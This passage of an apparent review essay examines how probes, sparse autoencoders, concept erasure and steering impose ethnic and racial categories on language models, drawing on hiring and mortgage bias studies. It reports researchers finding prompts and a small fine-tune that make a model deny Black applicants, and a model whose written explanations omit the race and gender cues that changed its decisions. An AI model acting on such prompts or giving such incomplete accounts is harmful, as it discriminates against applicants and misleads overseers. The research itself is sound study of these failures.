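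Accuracy does not always show the difference this clearly. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a case from Voita and Titov in which a probe reached 97.5 percent accuracy on the real task and 91.9 percent on a control task with random labels. Voita and Titov also measured how many bits it takes to encode the labels given the activations. The real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470, so the real labels were much easier to read from the activations.

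Both checks guard against probes that memorise, but neither would distinguish between the seven divisions of names. Random labels for individual names would be hard for a probe to learn, because each group would contain both labels. All seven divisions would be easy to learn, so all seven would pass. A more useful control would shuffle the labels of whole groups. For example, Hu and colleagues could have trained another probe to separate statements about Chinese and Mexican people from all the others. If it had worked as well as the "Asian" probe, that probe's success would be weak evidence for the category "Asian".

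Claim 4 does not follow from claim 3, because a model can hold information it never uses. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can be highly accurate for properties the model does not need for its task. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how important the property was to the task.

In a causal test, researchers change a model's activations and check whether its output changes. Elazar and colleagues removed a property by training a probe to detect it, deleting the directions the probe relied on, and repeating the procedure. They then compared the drop in performance with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. Without this comparison, the drop might only show that deleting any directions does harm.

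Probes and causal tests can give different results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, and its probes were almost perfectly accurate at every layer of both. Changing the activations along a single direction had the expected effect in Chameleon-7B, but changing them along either one direction or sixteen had no selective effect in BAGEL, apparently because the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

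Unlike a probe, a causal test could favour one of the seven divisions. If setting x to zero changed a model's guesses about people's languages, and setting y or z to zero did not, the division between Indian and other names would matter for that task. Another task might depend on a different division. Setting x to zero also affects more than one division at once. The test for Chinese names adds x, y and z, so its total falls from 3 to 2, and the other totals change as well.

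A negative result is harder to interpret. If deleting a direction has no effect, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, which is presumably why *Refit the Probe* is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Similarly, a failed probe shows only that this kind of probe could not detect the property at that layer.

### Larger SAEs split categories

Nobody gives a sparse autoencoder (SAE) a list of groups, but the categories it finds still depend on how many features researchers allow.

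Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger SAEs add new categories and split old ones. They compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured whether the smaller one then rebuilt the activations more accurately. Some features improved accuracy because they added information the smaller SAE had been missing. Others reduced it because they duplicated information already there, often as more specific versions of existing features.

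To illustrate splitting, suppose a small SAE has one feature for text about South Asians, while a larger SAE trained on the same model has separate features for Tamil, Punjabi and Bengali text but no general one. A researcher using the small SAE would report that the model has the category "South Asian", and a researcher using the larger one would report three narrower categories.

Larger SAEs can also merge categories that cut across one another. In an example from Leask and colleagues, objects have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and activate only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Similarly, an SAE trained on text about several languages and religions could learn a feature for "Tamil Christian"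 but none for "Tamil" or "Christian".

Researchers can partly break up features that combine several concepts by training a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first. Leask and colleagues found that a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that the choice of autoencoder size is subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes.

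The list does not become complete at some larger size either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically that an idealised SAE with enough room can keep splitting features until each distinct direction in the data has its own. India's 2011 caste survey had a similar problem, because people could write in any answer and officials had no rule for merging the variants.

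### Absorption leaves gaps in general categories

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a problem that is harder to notice. An SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B had a feature that seemed to activate reliably on words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead and supplied the first-letter information, which the researchers confirmed by removing that part of the feature. They call this absorption because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. They found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published.

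The cause is the penalty on total strength, which the following invented ethnic example illustrates. Suppose a model represents text about Indian Tamils as the sum of an "Indian" direction and a "Tamil" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. An SAE can rebuild this activation exactly in two ways:

- two features, "Indian" and "Tamil", each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2
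- one feature that points halfway between the two directions, at strength √2, for a total of about 1.41

The second way gives a lower training loss, so training favours it. The "Indian" feature is then active on text about Punjabis, Bengalis and Gujaratis but not on text about Tamils. Someone who looked at its most active passages would see many kinds of Indians and label it "Indian", with no sign that Tamils were missing. A developer who switched it off to stop a model from favouring or penalising Indian applicants would leave the treatment of Tamils largely unchanged.

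The proof by Chanin and colleagues assumes a strict hierarchy, in which the specific concept never appears without the general one. Real groups often don't fit such a hierarchy. In this example, text about Sri Lankan Tamils would weaken the effect, because the merged feature would wrongly mark that text as "Indian".

Dorrell describes the general feature that remains after absorption as a category for "not one of the other low-level categories". This makes it a residual category with a general name, as "Hindu" was in colonial censuses. In the example, "Indian" would mean "Indian, except Tamil".

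Dorrell also found that an SAE can fit one kind of text but not another. On English web text like its training data, an SAE for GPT-2 Small satisfied the mathematical conditions for all 14 million pairs of features tested. On French and German Wikipedia, some pairs failed. One feature that responded to French loan words in English was active across much of the French text. A feature that researchers have labelled using English passages about a group may therefore behave differently in that group's own language.

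### Different random seeds, different features

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close match in the other SAE for both encoding and decoding. In SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared.

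In a smaller model, Pythia 160M, two SAEs trained from different random seeds shared 42 percent of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on it, about 35 percent of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest counterpart in another SAE was active on characters inside longer words.

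In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that the result is less alarming than it first appears. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in 5 percent or fewer. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, whose SAEs for Llama were eight times as large and whose matching rule was stricter. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing many unstable features barely affected the model's predictions, whereas removing far fewer stable ones clearly damaged them.

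That helps more with broad categories than with small groups. The unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and they often responded to fragments of spelling. The GPT-2 feature for "race, ethnicity, nationality, and religion" on Neuronpedia is active on only 0.131 percent of tokens, and a feature for one minority would probably be rarer. Researchers should check that a small group's feature reappears before drawing conclusions from it, although rarity alone does not make a feature unstable.

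This check is needed even when a feature has a convincing label. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. They found almost no stable features, yet automatically written labels could still score well.

When a feature disappears with a new seed, the information it captured may remain. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs occupied much the same region of the activation space but divided it differently. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. They show that models represent concepts such as age, temperature and colour along curved surfaces, and that SAEs cover each surface with patches. Several sets of patches can cover the same surface equally well. They therefore look for groups of features that tend to switch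 on together, or to exclude one another, and treat each group as a unit.

They did not test ethnicity or religion. If a model represents closely related dialects or neighbouring regions as a continuum, the boundaries between features could be as arbitrary as those between patches. This would be less of a problem for sharply separate groups.

Researchers proposed several fixes for SAEs in 2026. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on an SAE's weights to make its features more consistent between seeds. *C²R* (2026) penalises inconsistency across texts and reports much less splitting and absorption, with activations rebuilt no less accurately. *Tree SAE* (2026) trains features in a hierarchy, so that a general feature can stay active alongside a specific one.

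Placing "Tamil" under "Indian" in a hierarchy works only if all Tamils are Indian, and a Tamil Muslim would need a place under both "Tamil" and "Muslim". *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes SAEs that learn more flexible graphs of features. These methods may make feature lists more reliable, but whoever chooses a tree or a graph still decides how groups can relate to one another.

### Where the labels come from

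Researchers also make choices before any model is involved. In their Singapore hiring audit, Tan and colleagues represented the census category "Indian" with mainly Tamil Hindu markers, including the Tamil language, Bharatanatyam dance and distributing food at a temple. They chose the markers using local knowledge and public information about community activities, and described them as reductive stereotypes. The census could also count a Punjabi Sikh or a Tamil Muslim as Indian, but their résumés would be different.

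Tan and colleagues asked 32 volunteers to identify the candidates' backgrounds. Once the volunteers had seen all the markers, they got every ethnicity right. This shows that people in Singapore recognise the stereotypes, but not that the markers represent the people in the census category. The "Indian" candidates came last when models compared résumés head to head, but they might have ranked differently with Sikh or Muslim markers.

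Researchers sometimes use labels without knowing how they were assigned. Much of the research on algorithmic fairness refers to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS gave more false warnings about Black defendants than white ones. The race labels came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. Police may record a person's race from what the person says, other state records or an officer's impression, and the same person's race can differ between records.

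To find out how common such uncertainty is, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers that mentioned race from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing. Of these, 24 never defined racial categories, and 12 left the categories for later users to fill in. The other 24 used 14 different schemes. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white, or close equivalents.

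Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their approach. Of the 24 with specific categories, 9 gave a reason, and only 3 explained how they classified people of more than one race. Some researchers kept the categories that came with their data. Others used two classes because their algorithm could not handle more, or merged small groups to get a large enough sample. One paper had no data on race and used the first binary variable in the data set as a substitute.

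None of the papers used the exact American census categories. Data sets and software influenced how these researchers divided people more than the official list did. The sample is small and comes from the early years of one conference, one researcher did the coding, and most of the papers were not about the inside of language models. But researchers who use probes face the same practical pressures, and Hu and colleagues also dropped categories that had too few patients.

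### Inferring groups from segregation

Benthall and Haynes propose detecting segregation instead of using racial labels. Their proposal is based on the view that societies maintain race by sorting people into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs and then treating the unequal results as natural. An algorithm that detected this sorting could identify the groups that need protection without anyone having to declare their race.

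The usual measure of segregation cannot do this. For Black and white residents, it is

D = ½ × sum over neighbourhoods of |w_i/W − b_i/B|

where w_i and b_i are the numbers of white and Black people in neighbourhood i, and W and B are the totals for the whole area. D is 0 if both groups are spread in the same way and 1 if they never share a neighbourhood. Someone must already have labelled every resident before a researcher can calculate it.

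Benthall and Haynes start with data about people's appearance, social class and national origin. They add up these traits for each neighbourhood and find the combination that varies most between neighbourhoods, known as the first principal component. They score each person on this combination and use a cut-off to divide people into groups. Developers can then check whether another system treats the groups fairly.

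This method would adapt to each place instead of forcing American categories on another country, and it might reveal a segregated group that no official list contains. But the researchers still have to choose which traits to include and where to put the cut-off. If rich and poor neighbourhoods differ from each other more than other neighbourhoods do, the groups it finds may mostly reflect class.

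Benthall and Haynes did not implement or test their proposal. To test it, they suggest comparing the inferred groups with existing racial labels. If the two matched, the method would have rebuilt the categories it was meant to avoid, and if they didn't, critics could argue that it failed to address racial inequality. Hanna and colleagues add that a measure based on housing may not suit policing or employment, where race works differently. They call replacing race with inferred categories a "grave error" because race still affects how people treat one another, whether or not an algorithm finds it. Inferred groups seem more useful as a supplement to people's own answers, especially for finding groups that the list omits.

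### A census, a probe and an SAE compared

Researchers who study a model face the same five choices as the authors of a census, though some of them look like technical settings.

| Choice | Census | Probe | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fine | officials choose the categories | researchers choose the labels | number of features and sparsity penalty |
| More than one group? | depends on the question | no, if the highest score wins; yes, with a separate probe for each group | yes, but the penalty discourages it |
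| Residual category | often "Other" | often none, with the examples dropped | general features with gaps, and whatever the SAE fails to rebuild |
| Who assigns | respondents, enumerators or coders | whoever labelled the text, then the probe | the trained encoder; people or models add the names |
| Who revises | a government or parliament | researchers, by relabelling and retraining | whoever trains the next SAE; a new seed also changes the list |

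A probe resembles a census more than an SAE does. Researchers write the list of categories and assign people to them, so outsiders can at least read the labels and object to them. Much of an SAE's classification depends on numerical settings that nobody chose with ethnic groups in mind. For example, the sparsity penalty can affect whether Tamils count as Indian, but the developer who sets it is unlikely to think about that.

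The residual category is the easiest of these choices to overlook. American officials noticed gaps in their list of races as "Some Other Race" grew. An SAE provides no such signal by default, because the part of an activation it fails to reconstruct isn't labeled with a name or group. Researchers could look for gaps by comparing the size of this unexplained part across texts about different groups, including groups that no feature label mentions. They could also train SAEs of several sizes with several random seeds and report which group categories appear in most of them.

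## What is imposed when a category is removed

Before a developer can remove ethnicity from a model's internal representations, someone has to sort people by ethnicity. Erasure methods need examples labeled by group to find which directions in those representations to remove, so the choice of labels determines which differences between people the model loses and which it keeps.

### Projection and the midpoint

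The simplest edit uses the difference between two groups' average activations, rescaled to length 1. Call this direction u. For any activation v, the number u · v is its position along u, and projection removes it:

edited v = v − (u · v) u

Every activation then has position 0 along u and keeps its position in all directions at right angles to u.

Zero can be an unnatural value, however. If both groups normally lie between 50 and 60 on the line, an activation at 0 is unlike anything the model produced in training. Karvonen and Marks found that this kind of edit left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. They therefore used affine editing, which moves every activation to a chosen point b on the line:

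edited v = v − (u · v − b) u

They put b halfway between the two groups:

b = ½ × (u · average for group A + u · average for group B)

Karvonen and Marks made this edit at every token and every layer, along a Black–White direction and a male–female direction. The edit stops at a neutral point, whereas Hu and colleagues reversed neurons to push activations away from the wrong label.

### Equal averages

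*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that an edit defeats linear probes if and only if it leaves every group with the same average activation. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. If all the averages coincide, the probe gives every group the same average score, and under the usual (convex) measures of error it can do no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a linear probe can always exploit the difference.

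LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the group averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the space so that activations vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions in which the group averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. Every group's average moves to the overall average of the data, which may not be midway between the original group averages.

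Groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose half of group A is at −1, half is at 1, and everyone in group B is at 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe can't separate them, but the rule "more than ½ away from 0" sorts everyone correctly. Language models can compute such rules. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear method without destroying useful information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

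### The list of groups fixes what disappears

The averages of k listed groups differ in at most k − 1 independent directions (one for two groups, two for three), so erasing the groups removes at most that many. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from a model by removing 17 dimensions. The repeated deletion that Elazar and colleagues had used removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information.

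The limit is three directions for Singapore's four races and 55 for China's 56 nationalities. For the 4,147 castes that the Indian government attributed to the 1931 census, it is 4,146, more than five times the number of dimensions in GPT-2 Small.

Differences outside the removed directions survive. In the following invented example, a model has two numbers for each applicant, x and y, and scores applicants by adding them. A developer edits the Black–White direction to its midpoint:

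| Group | Average (x, y) before | After | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Black | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| Tamil | (0.5, 3) | (0, 3) | 3.5 | 3 |
| Malay | (0.5, −3) | (0, −3) | −2.5 | −3 |

The White and Black averages differ only in x, and their midpoint is 0, so the edit sets x to 0 for everyone. White and Black applicants become indistinguishable, and the gap between their scores falls from 4 to 0. Tamil and Malay applicants remain fully distinguishable because y is positive for one group and negative for the other. The gap between their scores stays at 6, but an auditor who tested only Black and White names would find no bias.

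Adding the two missing groups under one heading would not help. Suppose the developer lists White, Black and "Asian", and the data contain equal numbers of Tamils and Malays. The "Asian" average is then (0.5, 0), so the three averages still differ only in x, and LEACE removes only x. The edit makes the averages of all three official categories equal but leaves Tamils and Malays as far apart as before.

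Real averages would rarely cancel out so neatly. But an edit fitted to a broad category can reflect only the average of that category's members, which depends on who is in the data. If nine in ten of the "Asian" examples were Tamil, the edit would remove much of what distinguishes Tamils from white and Black people.

### How debiasing began

Researchers first tried this kind of edit on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) is named after an analogy that such embeddings produced. The researchers calculated a gender direction from ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she", and removed it from words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse". They also made these words equally distant from both members of each gendered pair. The original embeddings had produced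 the analogy "midwife is to doctor", and one of the most stereotyped analogies left after the edit was "hostess is to bartender".

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended the method to race (Black, Caucasian and Asian) and religion (Christianity, Judaism and Islam). The edit reduced the associations between these groups and stereotyped words. But the researchers had trained the embeddings on American Reddit posts and taken the word lists, none of which included Hindus or Sikhs, from American research. They warned that the lists might not suit other countries.

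In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that much of the bias remained after Bolukbasi's edit. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the association of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy. The edit had hardly changed the distances between ordinary words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Manzini and colleagues found similar clusters for race and religion.

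Later methods removed more directions, and LEACE added a proof that no linear probe could recover the category from the data used to fit the edit. That proof did not guarantee fair decisions. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a model's activations for short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at identifying professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but widened the gap again to 0.158. The edit gave men and women the same average activation overall, but they could still differ within a profession such as nursing.

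### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tested whether such edits work in modern chatbots. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the name and pronouns to signal a Black or white man or woman. They then had each model decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, and they averaged the results over the four.

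With short prompts, the warnings seemed to work, and racial gaps stayed below about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap rose from 2 points to 11 in Mistral Small and reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all tests, the gaps in interview rates reached as much as 12 points, and they always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

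The gaps were hard to predict. In the three commercial models, the gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before answering, and returned when the prompt instructed them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its written explanations never mentioned race or gender.

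The researchers could edit only the four models with public weights. The edit typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 point. It worked on longer, more realistic prompts even though they had calculated the directions from a separate set of short, artificial ones.

The test with alumni groups compared Howard with Georgetown University and Morehouse with Emory University, to keep location and academic standing roughly similar. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and an edit along a race direction removed most of the gap. Colleges differ in prestige as well as racial makeup, but the edit would probably not have worked so well if prestige had caused the gap.

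The edit had costs, which varied between models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates below are averages over all candidates with realistic prompts:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
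| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

### Equal mortgage decisions from unequal activations

A model can also treat two groups equally and still represent them differently. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studied Gemma 3 12B, one of the models that had shown bias in hiring. The two Bank of England researchers gave it 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names, and it gave the two applications different decisions in only 22 pairs.

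The average difference between the two sets of activations grew from almost 0 in the model's first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Throughout, it was only about 1 percent of the size of the activations themselves. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. In some middle layers, a strong enough push towards the Black average turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing applicants with Black names towards the white average had much less effect. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the push towards the white average had the greater effect.

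Any difference between names might have produced such results, so the researchers repeated the test, comparing white names with other white names and Black names with other Black names. The differences in activations were much smaller, and adding them reversed far fewer decisions. This suggests that the model distinguishes racial groups and not just individual names. However, the smaller differences also made the within-race pushes weaker, so pushes of equal size would have been a better control.

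The hidden difference left the model open to manipulation. Tripathy and Buckmann used another model to search for prompts that would lower approvals for Black names without mentioning race. The most effective prompt included an instruction to judge "social credibility" partly by name and region. With it, Gemma approved 37.6 percent of applicants with white names and 10.0 percent of those with Black names. The best prompt from another of the four searches produced a gap of less than 2 percentage points. They also trained the model to deny Black applicants by adjusting only 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters. This shows that the model could easily tell the groups apart, but it doesn't show that the model already associated Black names with bad credit.

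They did not test erasure and leave open whether removing the category would be best. They also found no feature for race with sparse autoencoders, so a developer who relied on feature labels might have concluded that there was nothing to remove.

### The case for removal

The moral argument for removal is that two applicants with the same qualifications should get the same answer. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) apply this principle to bias in both directions, testing 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, selected candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. An instruction or training method that corrects for one bias may overshoot and create the opposite one. Editing to a midpoint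 avoids this because the developer does not need to know which group the model favours.

The practical argument is that prompts are unreliable. Gao and colleagues gave the models little information about the employer, so a model that showed no gap in their test might still show one with a realistic prompt, as Gemma 3 12B did. Employers write too many different prompts for anyone to test them all.

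Deleting revealing words from the input is a simpler alternative, and for gender it can work just as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, an online forum post, re-examined SHIFT, a method that removes sparse autoencoder features that a person judges irrelevant to the task. In the original test, a classifier learned to tell nurses from professors using biographies in which gender perfectly matched profession. It was 63 percent accurate on balanced data, and SHIFT with further training raised this to 93 percent. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" before training gave up to 93.7 percent. Samuel Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, accepted the criticism but replied that SHIFT can reveal a misleading cue that nobody had noticed, while deletion requires knowing the cue in advance.

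That advantage matters more for ethnicity than for gender in English, because a few pronouns and titles carry much of the information about gender. Chen and Xiao's models could often predict an applicant's background from community work and interests alone. An employer who deleted all such details would learn little about the applicant's life outside work.

### Groups outside the list

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they studied race only as Black or white. Their edit gives no reason to expect better treatment of Tamils or Malays, and applicants with Tamil or Malay markers ranked near the bottom in the Singapore study. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a recruitment audit covering four racial and ethnic groups, also describes its list as a simplification.

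Removing one category can also worsen a model's treatment of others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing methods to ten models, targeting race, religion, gender or profession. They took the race direction from pairs such as "Black person" and "White person". They scored the models on both coherent language and a lack of preference for stereotypes. The score improved significantly on the targeted category in only 20.6 percent of cases, and fell significantly in 31.5 percent of tests on other categories.

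Religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations. Some of this may be noise, because the benchmark had only 78 examples on religion, compared with 976 on race. Another possible cause, suggested by Chand and colleagues, is that models learn religion, ethnicity and gender from text that closely links the three. The results do not show that every edit has such side effects, because only two of the four methods were projections, and both moved activations to zero, a step that had damaged some of Karvonen and Marks's models.

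Developers could extend the list, since each additional group requires erasing at most one more direction out of hundreds or thousands, and Karvonen and Marks suggest erasing several directions at once. But somebody must find and label text about each new group, and decide whether Ahmadis count as Muslims or Sri Lankan Tamils as Indian. A developer can also check an edit against groups that weren't used to fit it. In the example above, a test with Tamil and Malay names would have revealed the remaining gap of 6.

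### The midpoint as a norm

An edit that makes two groups alike must also decide what they will be like. Moving both groups to the midpoint gives them equal weight, whatever their size. LEACE moves them to the overall average, so the larger group counts for more. In the example, if the data contained only white and Black applicants and 80 percent were white, LEACE would set x to

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2

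instead of 0. Every applicant would then score 1.2 points higher than under the midpoint edit. Both edits treat white and Black applicants equally, but with a pass mark of 1, white and Black applicants would all pass under one edit and all fail under the other.

Something similar seems to have happened in Gemma 3 12B, where the edit raised the average interview rate by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that cannot explain the whole increase here. Raising a disadvantaged half of the candidates to the level of the other increases the average by half the gap. Even if the gaps for race and gender had both been 12 points, closing them would have added only about 12 points in total. The edit apparently also made the model more lenient towards everyone.

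An employer with a fixed number of interviews can largely avoid this problem by ranking the candidates, since adding the same amount to every score does not change their order. Other employers could adjust the pass mark after the edit. An unedited model also has a norm, which nobody chose. The midpoint is at least symmetrical between the two groups that define it, but that does not justify using it for anyone else. The same edit moves a Tamil applicant to a point halfway between Black and white Americans.

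### Tasks that need the category

Suppose that a disease is more common in one ethnic group than in another, and that a hospital wants a model to detect the disease without revealing the patient's group. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that an edit like LEACE, which makes the groups' overall averages equal, cannot fully achieve both aims. Let m₁ be the average edited activation for patients with the disease and m₀ the average for patients without it. If the edit hides the group among patients with the same diagnosis, these averages are the same in both groups. With disease rates p_A and p_B, the difference between the groups' overall averages is then

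(p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀)

LEACE requires this difference to be zero. If the disease rates differ, m₁ must equal m₀, and a linear probe can no longer detect the disease. LEACE can avoid this only by leaving some information about ethnicity among patients with the same diagnosis.

He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that makes the group averages equal separately for patients with and without the disease. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the diagnosis was a collapsed lung and the property to hide was a chest tube rather than ethnicity. It restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost, and hid the tube about as well among patients with the same diagnosis. Fitting it requires data labeled with both the diagnosis and the hidden property, and an attacker can still guess the property from the diagnosis.

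Doctors also disagree about when they need race. American laboratories long used a formula for kidney function that adjusted the result for Black patients, until leading kidney organisations recommended one without race in 2021. In cases like this, race may stand in for something that a doctor could measure directly. Ethnicity can stand in for a skill in hiring, too. An employer looking for a Tamil-speaking nurse needs to know whether an applicant speaks Tamil, not whether she is "Indian". But when a model infers ethnicity largely from language, erasing the ethnic category may make it worse at identifying applicants who speak Tamil.

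A commenter on the SHIFT post objects more broadly that debiasing makes models "genuinely incapable of seeing the problems" that developers want to solve. A model that no longer represents ethnicity would be a poor choice for reading complaints to find out whether a landlord turns away Tamil tenants.

This objection is strongest against a permanent edit. Karvonen and Marks change activations while the model runs, so a company could use the edit when screening résumés and switch it off when investigating complaints. They aim to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, not to remove everything the model knows about them. Detecting bias in the hiring model does not require the model to represent race, because the researchers knew which name they had put on each résumé and could compare interview rates before and after the edit.

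### The dispute over colour-blind editing

Some critics object to the goal of race-neutral decisions itself. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, Watson-Daniels (2024) draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's account of how apparently neutral principles can justify racial inequality. For example, an appeal to equal opportunity that leaves out who was denied opportunities in the past can turn a debate about exclusion into one about whether the excluded group now gets preferential treatment. Watson-Daniels urges researchers on algorithmic fairness to consider this history and the experience of minorities.

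An edit to the midpoint ensures only that a model treats similar résumés similarly. The résumés still reflect applicants' schools, unpaid internships and earlier employers' decisions. If discrimination has given Black applicants weaker résumés on average, an edited model will still select fewer of them for interviews. Because the models in Karvonen and Marks's study favoured Black and female candidates, the edit in practice took away that advantage.

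Supporters of the edit can reply that this advantage was a poor remedy for past discrimination. It depended on the wording of the prompt, went to anyone with the right name or college, and did not appear in the models' explanations. An employer who wants to compensate for exclusion could adopt an open policy, which applicants and courts can examine. This reply is weaker where the law forbids such policies or employers do not want them, because nothing would then replace the advantage the edit removes.

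The two sides disagree less about measurement. France's limits on ethnic statistics make discrimination harder to prove, but a company can hide race from its hiring model and still let auditors compare outcomes by race. Those comparisons could show whether the edited model rejects more Black applicants because of a requirement that has little to do with the job, such as an unpaid internship. If the company keeps no data on applicants' race, auditors can still submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, but this test can't detect the effect of the internship requirement because both résumés in a pair list the same internships.

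## What is imposed when a group's features are steered

Erasing a category makes groups more alike inside a model. Steering towards a group makes the model's text more like that group, so somebody first has to decide what the group is like. The operation itself is a single addition. If h is the activation at some layer, v a direction and α the chosen strength, then

edited h = h + αv

A positive α pushes the text towards whatever v represents, and a negative α pushes it away. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, so if two applicants' activations are 3 units apart along v, they stay 3 units apart. Erasure instead moves all activations to the same position along a line.

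### Three uses of the same addition

A company that wants a chatbot's stories to sound more Indian can amplify the features for India. It then needs a definition of who belongs to the group and a description of what is typical of them.

A developer might instead want to weaken a single association, such as the overlap between Islam and violence that Simbeck and Mahran measured, without changing anything else the model has learned about Islam. This edit uses the model's existing category "Muslim", so Ahmadis benefit only if the model already treats them as Muslims. The developer also has to assume that the unfair part of the association can be removed separately. A model has to connect Muslims with violence to describe the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, where a gunman killed 51 people.

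A developer can amplify a general feature, such as one for neutrality, without a list of groups, relying on whatever the model has learned to treat as neutral. But checking whether the edit made the model fairer requires a test that includes such a list.

### Twenty-two countries as cultures

Khanuja and colleagues amplified the features of whole countries. They started from a collection of statements about customs and daily life in more than 240 countries and regions, and kept the 22 countries with at least 500 statements. England, Scotland and the United Kingdom each have an entry, while Egypt is the only African country and India the only South Asian one. For each country, the researchers sampled 100 statements and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write another 100 about less familiar customs, so about half of the statements used to represent India, for example, came from another language model.

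They turned the statements into a steering direction in four steps:

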